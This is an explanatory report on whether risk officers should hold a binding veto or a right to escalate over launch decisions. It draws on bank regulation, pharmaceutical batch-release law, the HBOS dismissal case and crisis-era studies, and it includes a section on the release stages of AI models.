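# Binding Veto or Right to Escalate: The Powers of Risk Officers in Launch Decisions

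## Who decides a launch and where the risk officer stands

A launch decision is the decision to release a product, or to let a vehicle depart, at a given time and on given terms. Many companies employ someone who judges the risks of a launch but is not responsible for its commercial result. Here, "risk officer" means anyone in that role, such as a chief risk officer in a bank or a safety officer in a rocket programme. In some companies, the risk officer holds a binding veto, which can stop the launch until the officer withdraws the objection or a named body lifts the veto. In others, the risk officer holds an escalation right, which allows them to take the objection to a higher decision-maker, who may still proceed.

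Suppose a bank plans to open an instant-loan service on Friday and has already paid for the advertising. On Thursday afternoon its risk officer gets the final test results, which show that the identity check lets through too many forged documents, and concludes that the service is unsafe.

If she holds a binding veto, she records her objection and the service stays closed on Friday. It cannot open until the head of lending fixes the check, brings evidence that changes her mind, or persuades the body named in the rules to lift the veto. If she holds an escalation right, she phones the chief executive and explains the results, and he decides. He may postpone the launch, or he may judge that the bank can absorb some fraud for a few weeks and open on schedule. It then matters a good deal whether the rules include a hold, meaning that the launch waits while someone decides the objection. Without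 a hold, if the board cannot meet before Monday, the service will lend money all weekend before the board discusses it.

### From proposal to release

By Thursday the loan service is near the end of a process that is similar in most large companies. The product team starts by writing a proposal that covers what the service does, who may use it, when it opens and what it should earn. The same team usually writes the first risk assessment, because it knows the product best. The risk function then challenges that assessment by questioning its assumptions, asking for further tests and setting out what would have to change before it could support the launch. Someone with authority over the business decides whether to launch. For a small product this is a division head, and for a large one it is a committee or the chief executive.

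An approved launch still carries residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to proceed with that risk. The approval settles only that the service opens, while the risk acceptance records who knew about the forged documents and went ahead. This step is easy to skip because the approval seems to include it. After the risk is accepted, engineers or operations staff release the product.

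Banks practise a formal version of this process, called new-product approval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US federal regulator of national banks, set out its expectations in *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017). A product that the bank dropped long ago and wants to bring back counts as new, and an existing product counts as expanded when the bank offers it to different customers or through a different channel. Before any of these starts, the OCC expects management to consult the functions with a stake in it, including independent risk management, and to check that the risks fit what the bank has said it is willing to bear. Management should tell the board about every material new activity, including what the checks found.

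The OCC also wants the bank to prepare an exit strategy in advance, with measures that signal when to use it. For the loan service, one measure might be a fraud rate above which the bank closes the service to new borrowers. Such a plan changes what the risk officer is arguing about on Thursday, because opening a service is a smaller step if the bank can shut it within the hour.

*Corporate governance* (2026), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, asks for a "full and frank" assessment of a new product under a variety of scenarios, with input from the risk function. If the bank lacks adequate risk management for the product, the product should wait until the bank has it. The loan service in the example should therefore not open on Friday. The Committee does not name the person who orders the delay, so a bank could give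 that power to its chief risk officer, a product committee or the chief executive and still satisfy the guideline. The OCC describes the risk function's part as consultation and the Committee describes it as input, so new-product approval, as supervisors describe it, fits a veto and a right to escalate equally well.

### The three lines, the chief executive and the board

Most large organisations describe the division of labour in this process with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) first published in 2013. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product and own its risk. The second line is the separate function that sets risk rules and challenges those teams. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two work, and reports to the board. The head of lending belongs to the first line and the risk officer to the second. The auditors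 would check some months later whether the bank handled Thursday's objection as its own rules require. In a late 2025 survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals, published by the IIA as *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% said their organisation used the model to divide work between the second and third lines.

The IIA's Three Lines Model gives almost no guidance on how much power the second line should have. The current version, issued on 8 July 2026 as one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, defines second-line roles by their "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". None of these is a power to stop anything. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, prefers this definition to the older idea that the second line "oversees" the first, because he regards risk management as help for people who make decisions. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line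 Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, he also asks which board or executive decisions the model would change, and finds none.

The consultant Jim DeLoach took nearly the opposite view of the function. In *Positioning the CRO to Succeed* (2014), he argued that a risk officer who coordinates, educates and evaluates may be useful, but is not necessarily a line of defence without "veto and escalation authority". The disagreement is about what risk officers are for, and a company has to settle it before it can write sensible launch rules. An adviser can do the job even if the chief executive overrules the advice, but a risk officer who is meant to be a line of defence provides little protection if the chief executive can always overrule them.

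The chief risk officer (CRO) heads the second line. The Basel Committee wants the CRO to report directly to the board or its risk committee, with unrestricted access to both and the chance to meet them without executive directors present. The board or the committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, and review the CRO's pay and budget. If the CRO is removed, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. These measures protect someone who may have to bring unwelcome news. They matter whether the CRO has a binding veto or only a right to escalate, because a chief executive who can quietly dismiss the CRO can get around even a veto.

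Practice is looser. Stewart's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (2026) reports that only 54% of the banks in a 2026 survey of the American industry had a CRO, although the share was 96% among banks with $5 billion to $10 billion in assets. In the same survey, 81% of respondents said that the CRO reported directly to the chief executive. The CRO may also report to the board, but the CRO's usual superior is the person whose launch date is at stake. The IIA's wider survey covered many kinds of organisations with a separate risk function. That function reported primarily to a CRO in 35% of them, to the chief executive in 20%, and to the board or one of its committees in about 12%.

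The chief executive runs the company and answers to the board for both its revenue and its risks. He is the natural person to decide when the head of lending and the risk officer disagree, but he is also compromised, because the revenue will show this quarter and the fraud may not. The board of directors selects and supervises him, and approves the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take to reach its goals. A board that meets every month or two is poorly placed to rule on individual launches, so it usually works through general limits and committees. The Basel Committee wants the risk committee to oversee the CRO, to have a majority of independent directors, and to be led by an independent director other than the board's chair. An objection that the chief executive has rejected would normally go to this committee next, if the rules allow it to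 be escalated further.

### Why the second line has no sales targets

Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest person whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass. The Basel Committee therefore wants banks to keep the risk function out of revenue generation, set risk staff's pay independently of the business they oversee, and judge those staff mainly on their own objectives. For the same reason, it says that a risk manager who used to run a business line should not oversee the activities he or she once ran.

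Some distance also helps second-line staff, who see many products at once, to notice patterns and emerging risks, as Mims notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of the new text. The lending team knows its own identity check, but the risk officer may know that two other products have failed in the same way.

Taking part in approvals can compromise a risk officer even without a financial incentive. In some banks the CRO sits on the committee that approves large loans, and may later have to criticise a loan they voted for. The Basel Committee notes that some banks have found it better to give the CRO a veto but no power to approve. This lets the officer block loans without sharing responsibility for approving them.

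The separation has limits and drawbacks. In its 2020 position paper, which the July 2026 statement replaced, the IIA held that second-line roles remain part of management and are "never fully independent" of it, whatever the reporting lines. Separation can also bring the risk officer in too late. Tom Jasper, chief operating officer of an American bank, told Stewart that risk officers should join a decision at its beginning instead of rubber-stamping it at the end. The bank in the example seems not to have done this. If the officer had seen the identity check in the spring, the bank would have changed the design, but on Thursday she can only let the check pass or stop the launch.

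### What a launch means for an AI model

The bank faces one main launch decision, while a company developing an AI model faces several, because the model can be in use long before the public hears of it.

A trained model is first used inside the company, where staff may have it write software, run experiments or operate other systems, sometimes with wide access to the company's computers. In staged access, the company opens the model to a few outside testers or chosen customers, then to more people as evidence comes in. External release makes the model generally available. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for anyone to download and run.

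These differ sharply in what the company can undo. It can switch off a model on its own servers, or go back to the previous version, within hours. It cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime, such as committing fraud or following dangerous advice. Internal use is also only partly reversible. Staff can stop running the model, but the code it wrote may by then be in use throughout the company's systems, and if an intruder copied the weights, shutting down the original does not disable the copy.

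A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, because existing copies will keep working even if it deletes its download page. Staged access keeps a release reversible only while the company keeps the weights to itself. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download, which in effect turned a limited release into a general one.

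So how much an objection can achieve depends on when the risk officer raises it. An officer who loses the argument over a hosted model on Friday can return on Monday with evidence from the weekend and may still win in time to prevent most of the harm. If the company publishes the weights on Friday, that evidence is of little use. An officer whose power covers only external release may find that the company has already been using the model internally for months. Any developer's launch rules therefore need to state which of these steps counts as the launch.

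### The range of powers

Several powers fall between a veto and a right to escalate, and it is hard to tell from a job title which power its holder has. Joint consent means that two or more people must agree to a launch. It resembles a veto because any of them can stop the launch by refusing, but if the risk officer does nothing, a launch subject to a veto goes ahead, while one subject to joint consent waits for her signature. The table lists the powers roughly from weakest to strongest and applies each to the loan service.

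| Power | What the risk officer can do about Friday's launch |
|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore |
| Escalation right | Take the objection to the chief executive or the board, who may still proceed |
| Escalation right with a hold | Do the same, while the launch waits for the answer |
| Delaying veto | Stop the launch for a limited time, or until the bank meets a stated condition |
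| Joint consent | Stop the launch by withholding an agreement that it needs |
| Binding veto that others can lift | Stop the launch until she withdraws the objection or a named body lifts the veto |
| Absolute veto | Stop the launch until she withdraws the objection; nobody else can lift the veto |

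## What makes a veto binding

A company can write the word "veto" into a risk officer's job description without giving her much power. Whether the officer in the bank example could really have kept the loan service closed on Friday depends on five questions:

1. Which decisions does the veto cover?
2. Whose decisions can it stop?
3. What happens if the officer stays silent?
4. Who can lift the veto?
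5. Can the company dismiss the officer for using it?

If the answer to any of the five questions gives the person who wants to launch a way around the veto, the veto is advisory rather than binding.

### Changing one answer at a time

Suppose the bank has given the strong answer to every question. The veto covers all new and changed products and binds everyone up to the chief executive. The head of lending must show the risk officer the test results two weeks before the service opens. Only the board's risk committee can lift the veto, and only the board can dismiss the officer. When she objects on Thursday, the service stays closed.

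If the veto covers only new products and the head of lending describes the service as an improvement to the bank's existing loans, the veto does not apply. The risk officer's objection then has no special force, and nobody needs to overrule it.

A veto also fails if it binds the head of lending but not the chief executive, because the head of lending can pass the decision to the chief executive, who can then approve the launch. Companies tend to send their largest launches to their most senior people, so the veto is least likely to apply when the stakes are highest.

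A veto is weaker if a launch can go ahead when the risk officer says nothing, because she can only object to what she knows about. If her veto lapses two days before the launch and the test results arrive after that, she loses it before she can read them. This rule also gives the product team a reason to share less with her and share it later, whereas requiring her signature gives them a strong reason to send her the evidence early.

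Calling a veto binding makes little sense without saying whom it binds. If the chief executive can lift the veto, he can hear the risk officer's objection and open the service anyway. Whatever the rules call it, the officer then has only a right to escalate and to hold the launch until the chief executive decides. A veto that only the risk committee can lift does bind the chief executive, although it does not bind the bank as a whole.

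Finally, a veto may not hold if the chief executive can dismiss the risk officer who issued it. After her dismissal, even an honest deputy might withdraw the objection for fear of losing his own job.

### The Qualified Person in European medicines

European medicines law gives an unusually strong veto to someone who works for the company. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every licensed manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person (QP), and a QP must certify each batch before the company releases it. The law prescribes the QP's education and practical experience, and the national medicines authority must register or approve the QP, depending on the country, as PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains.

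The European Commission's detailed guidance on batch release, *Annex 16* (2015), sets out the steps. Staff check how the factory made and tested the batch. A Qualified Person (QP) then certifies that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, which also fixes how the company must make and test it. The company moves the batch into saleable stock only after a QP has certified it. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company also needs safeguards against early release, such as separate, labelled storage or a computer system that keeps uncertified batches out of stock.

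So if the QP does nothing, the batch goes nowhere, as it would under joint consent.

The QP must personally ensure only that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records the certification. She is also responsible for 21 other points, including audits of the factories, the source of the starting materials, the test results and the completion of any investigations. She may delegate the work on these to trained staff or outside firms. The European Commission accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's quality system, but expects her to have continuing assurance that she can trust it. Because she relies largely on other people's work, she can certify a bad batch in good faith if she receives false records.

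The person who certifies a batch of medicine can refuse it if she has doubts, but she has less discretion than the word "veto" suggests. Suppose a drying oven ran too hot for twenty minutes while a factory was making blood-pressure tablets. She may still certify the batch if the finished tablets and their ingredients meet every registered specification and an investigation finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. If the tablets dissolve too slowly to meet their specification, the guidance does not allow her to certify them.

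After a refusal, management can complete the missing tests, investigate the oven and bring the QP new evidence. If it wants to keep using a changed process, it can ask the regulator to amend the marketing authorisation. It can also destroy the batch. But it cannot sell or export the batch, and a chief executive who is not a QP cannot sign in the QP's place.

The veto belongs to the office of QP, which several people at a large manufacturer may hold. This weakens the veto, because Annex 16 contains no rule against asking a second QP to look at a batch that the first has refused. The second QP would need detailed knowledge of the steps she was taking responsibility for, would have to take the deviation into account, and would put her own name in a register that inspectors can read for at least five years. These requirements should discourage shopping around for a signature, but they do not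 rule it out.

The law protects the QP from dismissal only indirectly, and a newly completed EU reform leaves this largely unchanged. The EU published Directive (EU) 2026/2649 on 3 December 2026, and it enters into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the paediatric research organisation EPTRI. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February contains the rules on QPs. DG SANTE, the Commission's health department, described the content of the agreement as final in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026).

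Under that text, a company must give the QP what she needs to do her work, including resources and access to the premises. If it replaces her unexpectedly, it must tell the national authority immediately. It must also have a QP at its disposal "permanently and continuously", so a small manufacturer that dismisses its only QP cannot release anything until it finds another. These rules make it difficult for a company to quietly dismiss a QP who has refused a batch, but they do not forbid the dismissal.

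A QP who gives in to a manager and signs for a batch also risks her profession. A country may suspend her as soon as it opens disciplinary proceedings against her for failing in her duties, and the suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned.

The same text allows an exception to the separation between first and second line. An individual who holds the manufacturing licence and has the right qualifications may act as QP for his own business. His signature would still be a legal condition of release, but he would be judging batches whose failure would cost him money.

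### The quality control unit in the United States

The American rule gives a similar power to a department. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" drug products, including those another company makes under contract, as well as ingredients, containers, packaging and labels. The unit also checks production records for errors and makes sure that staff fully investigated any that occurred. Under section 211.192, it must review and approve those records before the company releases a batch, so here too the company cannot release the batch if the unit does not respond.

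The unit exercises its power before the QP would sign, because it approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A production manager who expects a batch to fail therefore cannot loosen the test without the unit's approval. The company must also put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them.

Section 211.22 gives management no power to overturn a rejection. Managers can investigate, supply missing records or, where other rules allow it, reprocess the product and submit it again, but they cannot ship a rejected product merely because they disagree with the result.

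The section protects against dismissal less than the European rules do. It has no equivalent of the QP's registration with a national authority, or of the duty to report an unexpected replacement. Managers choose who works in the unit and can move them elsewhere. The American veto is as broad as the European one, and in some respects broader, but it depends more on the company not interfering with the people who hold it.

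### The veto that a bank may grant

Banks have much more freedom. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, does not require them to give the head of risk a veto. Its 2021 guidelines on internal governance let a bank grant one over decisions made below the management body (the EU's term for a bank's board and top executives), such as a credit decision, an investment decision or the setting of a limit. A bank that does so should specify what the veto covers, how people can escalate or appeal against it, and how the management body is involved.

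The bank can let its head of risk stop the launch of the loan service if the head of lending makes the decision, but not if the executive board does. In that case, the head of risk can challenge the decision, and the bank should record the grounds for the objection, but the board can still open the service on Friday.

The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (August 2025) keeps a separate section on the head of risk. It also includes an optional template for individual statements of roles and duties, which would be a sensible place for a bank to record any veto it grants.

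The table compares the bank's veto with the two vetoes in medicines. The entry on dismissing a head of risk comes from the EU's Capital Requirements Directive.

| Question | EU Qualified Person | US quality control unit | EU head of risk with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Release of every batch | Drug products, ingredients, packaging, labels and specifications | Those the bank specifies |
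| Whose decisions can it stop? | Anyone's in the company | Anyone's in the company | Those of people below the management body |
| What does silence do? | The batch waits | The batch waits | The bank decides |
| Who can lift it? | No manager, though another QP may certify the batch | No manager | Whoever the bank's appeals procedure names |
| Can the company dismiss the holder? | Yes, but it must report an unexpected replacement at once | Yes, with no special protection in section 211.22 | Only with the approval of the board in its supervisory role |

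Of the three, the head of risk is the best protected against dismissal but has the weakest power to stop anything. A bank could write rules that give the head of risk a veto close to the QP's over ordinary lending decisions, but it could also call an appeal to the chief executive a veto and still comply with the guidelines.

Some old evidence suggests that financial firms gave their risk officers more power to stop specific transactions on their own authority after the financial crisis. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, polled 180 financial professionals for the consultancy Navigant and asked who had this power. According to the Risk.net news report *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities*, the share naming the chief compliance officer had grown by 11% since the crisis began, and the share naming the chief risk officer by 9%. Corporate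 lawyers and price verification groups each gained 5%. Chief executives lost 4%, customer relationship managers 3%, and boards and sales departments 1% each.

These figures show little beyond the direction of change. A 9% gain for chief risk officers could mean a rise from 10% of firms to 19%, or from 60% to 69%. If the figures are percentage points, the gain is about 16 of the 180 respondents, and the fall for boards is about two. The question was also about individual transactions, and an officer who can block one large trade may have no power over a new product.

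### Powers that resemble a veto

Suppose the bank's officer has only a delaying veto, which can hold the loan service for two weeks, and each week of delay costs the bank £100,000 in wasted advertising and lost business. If repairing the identity check would satisfy her and costs less than £200,000, the head of lending saves money by doing it at once. If the repair costs £1 million, he saves money by waiting two weeks and launching with the fault. A delaying veto therefore gives the officer leverage over problems that are cheap to fix and much less over expensive ones, unless she uses the time to persuade someone with more power.

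The power to delay a launch can amount to a binding veto in practice. A two-week delay to a product for the Christmas market may mean that nobody buys it. An officer who can renew a delay as often as she likes can also block a launch indefinitely.

Where the delay depends on a condition, the officer's power depends largely on who judges whether the company has met it. "No opening until the identity check rejects 99% of forged documents" is hard to dispute, provided that both sides have agreed on the test. "No opening until the bank has addressed the concerns" is much more open to interpretation. If the officer decides when that has happened, she can hold the launch for as long as she remains unconvinced, but if the head of lending decides, he can go ahead without her agreement. The same question arises over the power of OpenAI's board committee to delay a release.

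Other officers control the evidence for a launch rather than the launch itself. The head of a testing laboratory may be able to withhold a report she considers unsound. If the rules forbid a launch without that report, she can stop the launch by withholding it. But the launch can still go ahead if the rules merely encourage testing or let the product team hire another laboratory.

Power over classification works in the same way. Under the Saudi central bank's *Board of Directors and Senior Management Responsibilities*, a bank's chief risk officer and chief compliance officer determine, in coordination with the product's developer, whether a change to a product is "material". This does not let them stop a launch, but it does let them stop colleagues from passing off a large change as a small one. In the loan example, it would have defeated the head of lending's claim that he was only improving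 an existing product. The power is considerable when paired with a veto over material changes, but on its own it decides only how much scrutiny the product gets.

The third case is an officer who refuses to sign a document that the launch does not need. Her refusal may embarrass the company and will look bad if the product fails, but the product still ships. A QP's refusal works because the law requires the signature and because uncertified batches are kept in quarantine, where sales staff cannot get them. A company that wants a signature to be binding needs both a rule requiring it and a barrier that prevents launch without it. For software, the barrier might be a release system that will not publish a new version without the officer's approval. If engineers can switch that check off whenever they are in a hurry, they can launch despite the officer's refusal.

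### Why batches suit a veto better than new products

Batch release is a very favourable setting for a veto. The marketing authorisation sets the specifications before the factory makes the batch, so the QP and the production manager argue about whether the tablets meet the standard, not what the standard should be. The regulator has already weighed the medicine's benefits against its risks, so the QP does not have to.

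The QP also makes this decision repeatedly. A manufacturer that releases hundreds of batches a year can compare refusals with what investigators later found and learn whether its QP is too strict or too lenient. A mistaken refusal usually means losing one batch, while the others still go to pharmacies. This makes a veto that no manager can overrule easier for everyone to accept.

The instant-loan service has none of these advantages. No regulator has registered an acceptable rate of forged documents. If 3% get through, the officer may call that reckless and the head of lending may call it normal for a new service, and neither can point to a figure they agreed on in the spring. The bank will open the service once, so it cannot learn much about the officer's judgement from this decision, and it would lose the whole launch if the officer refused. A binding veto here lets one person set the bank's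 appetite for risk as well as check that the bank has kept to it, and a board could reasonably object that setting it is the board's job.

There is still a case for a veto over new products, because that is where a company knows least about what can go wrong and where the people who built the product are most likely to be too optimistic about it. If a company gives its risk officer a veto over routine decisions but only a voice in novel ones, she has less power over the decisions that can bring bigger surprises.

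A company can partly solve this problem by judging a launch against a limit set in advance, as a QP judges a batch. Months before Friday, the bank could have agreed to open the service only if fewer than 0.5% of forged documents passed in a test of 10,000 applications. The officer could then hold a veto over whether the service had met that limit, and the head of lending would find it hard to complain about a standard he had accepted before he knew the result. Someone must still decide that 0.5% is low enough and that the forgeries in the test resemble the ones criminals will use. Under medicines law, the regulator makes that kind of decision when it grants or amends a marketing authorisation, and the QP checks batches against that authorisation. At a bank, the board or risk committee would have to make it.

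AI models fall on both sides of this line. When a developer updates a model and runs the same tests against the same limits as last time, the decision looks much like batch release, and a veto over failed tests is easy to define. But a new model that can do things the existing tests do not measure may pass them all and still worry the risk officer, and a veto limited to failed tests would not let her stop the launch.

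## What a right to escalate contains

The value of a right to escalate depends on whether the risk officer can reach the higher decision-maker directly, whether the launch waits for the decision, whether the objection is recorded in writing, whether the decision-maker must answer it with reasons, and whether the officer is protected from punishment for raising it. A company can grant any of these without the others.

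### The five parts

The other four parts depend on direct access. Suppose the risk officer in the bank example reports to the finance director, and only he speaks to the chief executive. She writes that 3% of forged documents get through the identity check, but he passes on only that "some fraud risk remains". The chief executive never hears her objection, so he never rejects it. Direct access lets her give the chief executive the figure herself, and take it to the board if he disagrees. DeLoach also wants the board to hold regular, compulsory private sessions with the risk officer, so that she doesn't have to ask for a special meeting, which could look like an accusation.

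Without a hold, anyone who can launch before the board meets can defeat a right to escalate. If the head of lending opens the service on Friday and the board meets on Monday, the directors have to decide whether to close a service that already has customers. Some who would have postponed the opening will balk at a public closure. If the company cannot take the product back, as with published model weights, the directors have nothing left to decide.

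The hold needs rules. If it has no end date, the officer can delay a launch for months by escalating one objection after another, which gives her an unintended delaying veto. If it ends after three days whether or not anyone has answered, the chief executive can wait it out instead of answering. A sensible rule names the person who decides, sets a deadline and keeps the launch on hold if that person misses it. It also makes an exception for urgent repairs, such as security fixes.

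A written record prevents later arguments about who knew what. Without one, the chief executive can say after a wave of fraud that the risk officer mentioned "some concerns", and the officer can claim to have predicted everything. Writing the objection down before the launch also makes the officer specify what she expects to go wrong and what evidence would change her mind. NASA has a formal dissent procedure for the same purpose.

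The duty to answer with reasons prevents the board from simply "noting" an objection and moving on. Suppose the chief executive replies that fraud losses cannot exceed £2 million because the bank will cap each loan at £500. The risk officer can check that. If she knows that the cap does not apply to returning customers, she can point out the mistake. If the cap does cover every loan, she may decide that he is right. Giving reasons takes up executives' time, so a company would probably reserve this duty for serious objections.

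Protection from dismissal stops the company from punishing the officer for using her other rights. Without this protection, a record can even count against her, because it gives an angry chief executive a list of every time she opposed him.

### Protection tested at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank that Halifax and Bank of Scotland formed when they merged in 2001. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in late 2004. Four years later HBOS came close to collapse and Lloyds TSB agreed to buy it. In written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. By his account, the finance director stopped the minutes from properly recording one warning, and the bank then gave the top risk job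 to a sales manager who had never worked in risk management.

HBOS said Moore lost his job in a reorganisation. It had KPMG, its auditor, investigate his allegations, and KPMG did not uphold them. Moore replied that a bank's own auditor was not an independent judge. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, considered the bank's changes to its risk function appropriate. Crosby, by then the regulator's deputy chairman, resigned soon after Moore's evidence appeared, but maintained that the allegations had no substance. Moore had brought a legal claim over his dismissal, which HBOS settled with a payment and a confidentiality agreement, so no tribunal ruled on why he lost his job.

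Later findings support Moore only in part. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), concluded that the risk function at HBOS had too little standing to challenge the business divisions. But the Commission traced most of the losses to corporate lending, while Moore's best-known warnings were about sales pressure in the retail bank.

Even on the bank's version of events, a chief executive could remove someone whose job was to criticise the business, and the investigation came afterwards. If Crosby had needed the board's consent first, the directors would have had to ask about his reasons while Moore still had his job. They might have consented anyway, since a board approval requirement protects a risk officer much less when the directors agree with the chief executive than when he is acting alone.

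### The American rule for large banks

The OCC included several of these parts in the heightened standards it adopted in 2014 (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D). Under these standards, the head of the risk function, called the chief risk executive, sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee approves her appointment, removal and pay, and no first-line executive may oversee her unit.

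The standards then set out when the risk function should speak up, and to whom.

| What the risk function finds | Whom it should tell |
|---|---|
| A material risk, or a significant difference between its assessment and that of a first-line unit | The chief executive, and the board or its risk committee |
| A first-line unit significantly departing from the bank's risk rules | The chief executive, and the board or its risk committee |
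| A material risk, or a significant difference between its assessment and the chief executive's | The board or its risk committee |
| The chief executive significantly departing from the risk rules, or failing to hold first-line units to them | The board or its risk committee |

On Thursday, the risk officer should report her disagreement with the head of lending to the chief executive and to the board or its risk committee. She does not have to wait for the chief executive's answer before telling the directors. If he sides with lending, she should also report her disagreement with him.

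This is closer to a duty than a right, which helps her because it is easier to tell the board that the chief executive is wrong when the regulator expects it than when she has chosen to do it. She still has to judge which differences are "significant", a word the standards don't define.

The standards are weak on timing because they set no deadline for reporting a disagreement and do not put a launch on hold while one is being escalated. They give a frequency only for reporting concerns about whether first-line units are keeping to their risk limits, which is at least once a quarter. The bank could open the loan service on Friday and the risk committee could hear of the dispute some weeks later.

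The board does not have to answer the objection either, though it may use the risk function's reports to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's decisions, and so has the power to stop the launch. The rules on risk limits are stricter. If a unit breaches a limit, the bank's procedures should require a written description of how the bank will resolve the breach, or has resolved it, and should attach consequences to breaches. If the bank had adopted a formal limit of 0.5% on forged documents, opening the service at 3% would force someone to explain in writing how the bank would resolve the breach. Without a limit, there is only a difference of opinion about the launch, and these rules do not require a written explanation.

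A bank can add the missing hold itself. The OCC expects first-line units to follow the policies and procedures that the risk function sets, and it expects the board or its risk committee to approve the overall framework. With the board's support, a chief risk executive could write a hold into the procedure for approving new products, and the head of lending would have to follow it. The head of lending also has a financial reason to take her seriously, because first-line pay should reflect how serious the problems found by the risk function were and how quickly the unit fixed them.

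### How many banks the rule covers

The standards apply to banks with average total assets of at least $50 billion, to smaller banks whose parent company controls one of those, and to any other bank that the OCC considers highly complex or unusually risky. On 30 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025). That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, and of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC now considers the standards too prescriptive, and its first example was the provisions on when the risk function should go to the chief executive or the board. It also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether.

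The proposal had not become law by the start of September 2026. The text in force in late August still had the $50 billion threshold, and the OCC's list of final rules for 2026, which runs to 1 September, contains no change to it. The list does include the April repeal of separate guidelines on how large banks should plan for recovery from a crisis.

Enforcement may weaken even if the text survives. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners therefore have less reason to ask whether a risk officer got a hearing over one loan service, unless the possible losses were large.

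### Influence and authority

Some experienced risk officers think formal power is the wrong thing to ask for. Eric Holmquist, a consultant at Capco and a former chief risk officer of Customers Bank, told Banking Dive that a chief risk officer should "lead by influence, not by authority". According to the same article, the industry once associated the role with a veto but has since reconsidered.

The case for influence starts from the limits of rulebooks, which cannot cover every risk. James Lam, a consultant who was a chief risk officer as early as the 1990s, argued that the officer's hardest task is to get managers to make intelligent decisions about risk themselves, including which risks to accept and what to charge for them. He also said that large listed American companies usually suffer major falls in market value because of strategic mistakes, such as a failed acquisition or product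 launch. Companies make such mistakes over months of planning. An officer whom colleagues trust may hear about the plan in time to change it, while one known mainly for saying no may hear about it too late.

Holmquist's own example is less persuasive, because an escalation right is for cases where managers disagree with the risk officer. When he told managers at Customers Bank that something did not fit the bank's strategy or risk appetite, they would reply that they had been thinking the same. Gale Simons-Poole, chief risk officer of the lender BHG Financial, admitted to Banking Dive that the officer will not always win, though she thought that speaking up still made everyone think more broadly.

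DeLoach takes the opposing view that a line of defence needs veto and escalation authority, mainly because the chief executive controls the risk officer's promotion, salary and bonus. He pointed to financial firms whose chief executives ignored their risk functions' warnings before the financial crisis because they were so intent on growth in subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit).

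His demand is narrower than it sounds. He discussed "veto and/or escalation authority" for cases where someone is breaking a regulation or an internal policy. For other disputes, he wanted a written procedure requiring people to escalate any significant issue on which the business and the risk function disagree. An officer could have both and still work mostly by persuasion, as Holmquist recommends. They would probably make her more persuasive, since the head of lending would know that the argument might reach the board.

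People who favour influence also want the officer to have job security. When Lam chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he wanted a written rule requiring the chief executive to get the committee's approval before hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer or changing the officer's pay.

Neither influence nor a right to escalate has any effect while the post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, went without a chief risk officer for much of 2022 and failed in March 2023. Unlike a medicines manufacturer without a Qualified Person, a bank without a chief risk officer can keep operating. The vacancy can't fairly be blamed for the failure, which came from rising interest rates and a run by depositors whose money was largely uninsured.

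### Two studies of risk officers in the financial crisis

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether banks with stronger risk officers fared better in the crisis. They collected governance data for 2006 from the annual reports and shareholder documents of American banks, 372 of which had complete data on the basic measures. They then tracked the banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for factors such as board size, board independence and the chief executive's ownership stake.

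Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others on both measures, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other risk-governance characteristics made no significant difference.

The result fits the case for direct access, but only 49 of the 372 banks had a chief risk officer on the executive board. The researchers also did not assign the reporting lines, and a cautious board may both insist on hearing from its risk officer and avoid risky loans. Finally, the study covers eighteen months of crisis, a period that favours caution. Aebi and colleagues point out that a strong risk officer might lower a bank's returns in a boom, an effect these data cannot measure.

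They also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. They argue that these boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' returns, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. A risk officer who escalates to such a board may find it keener on the launch than the chief executive.

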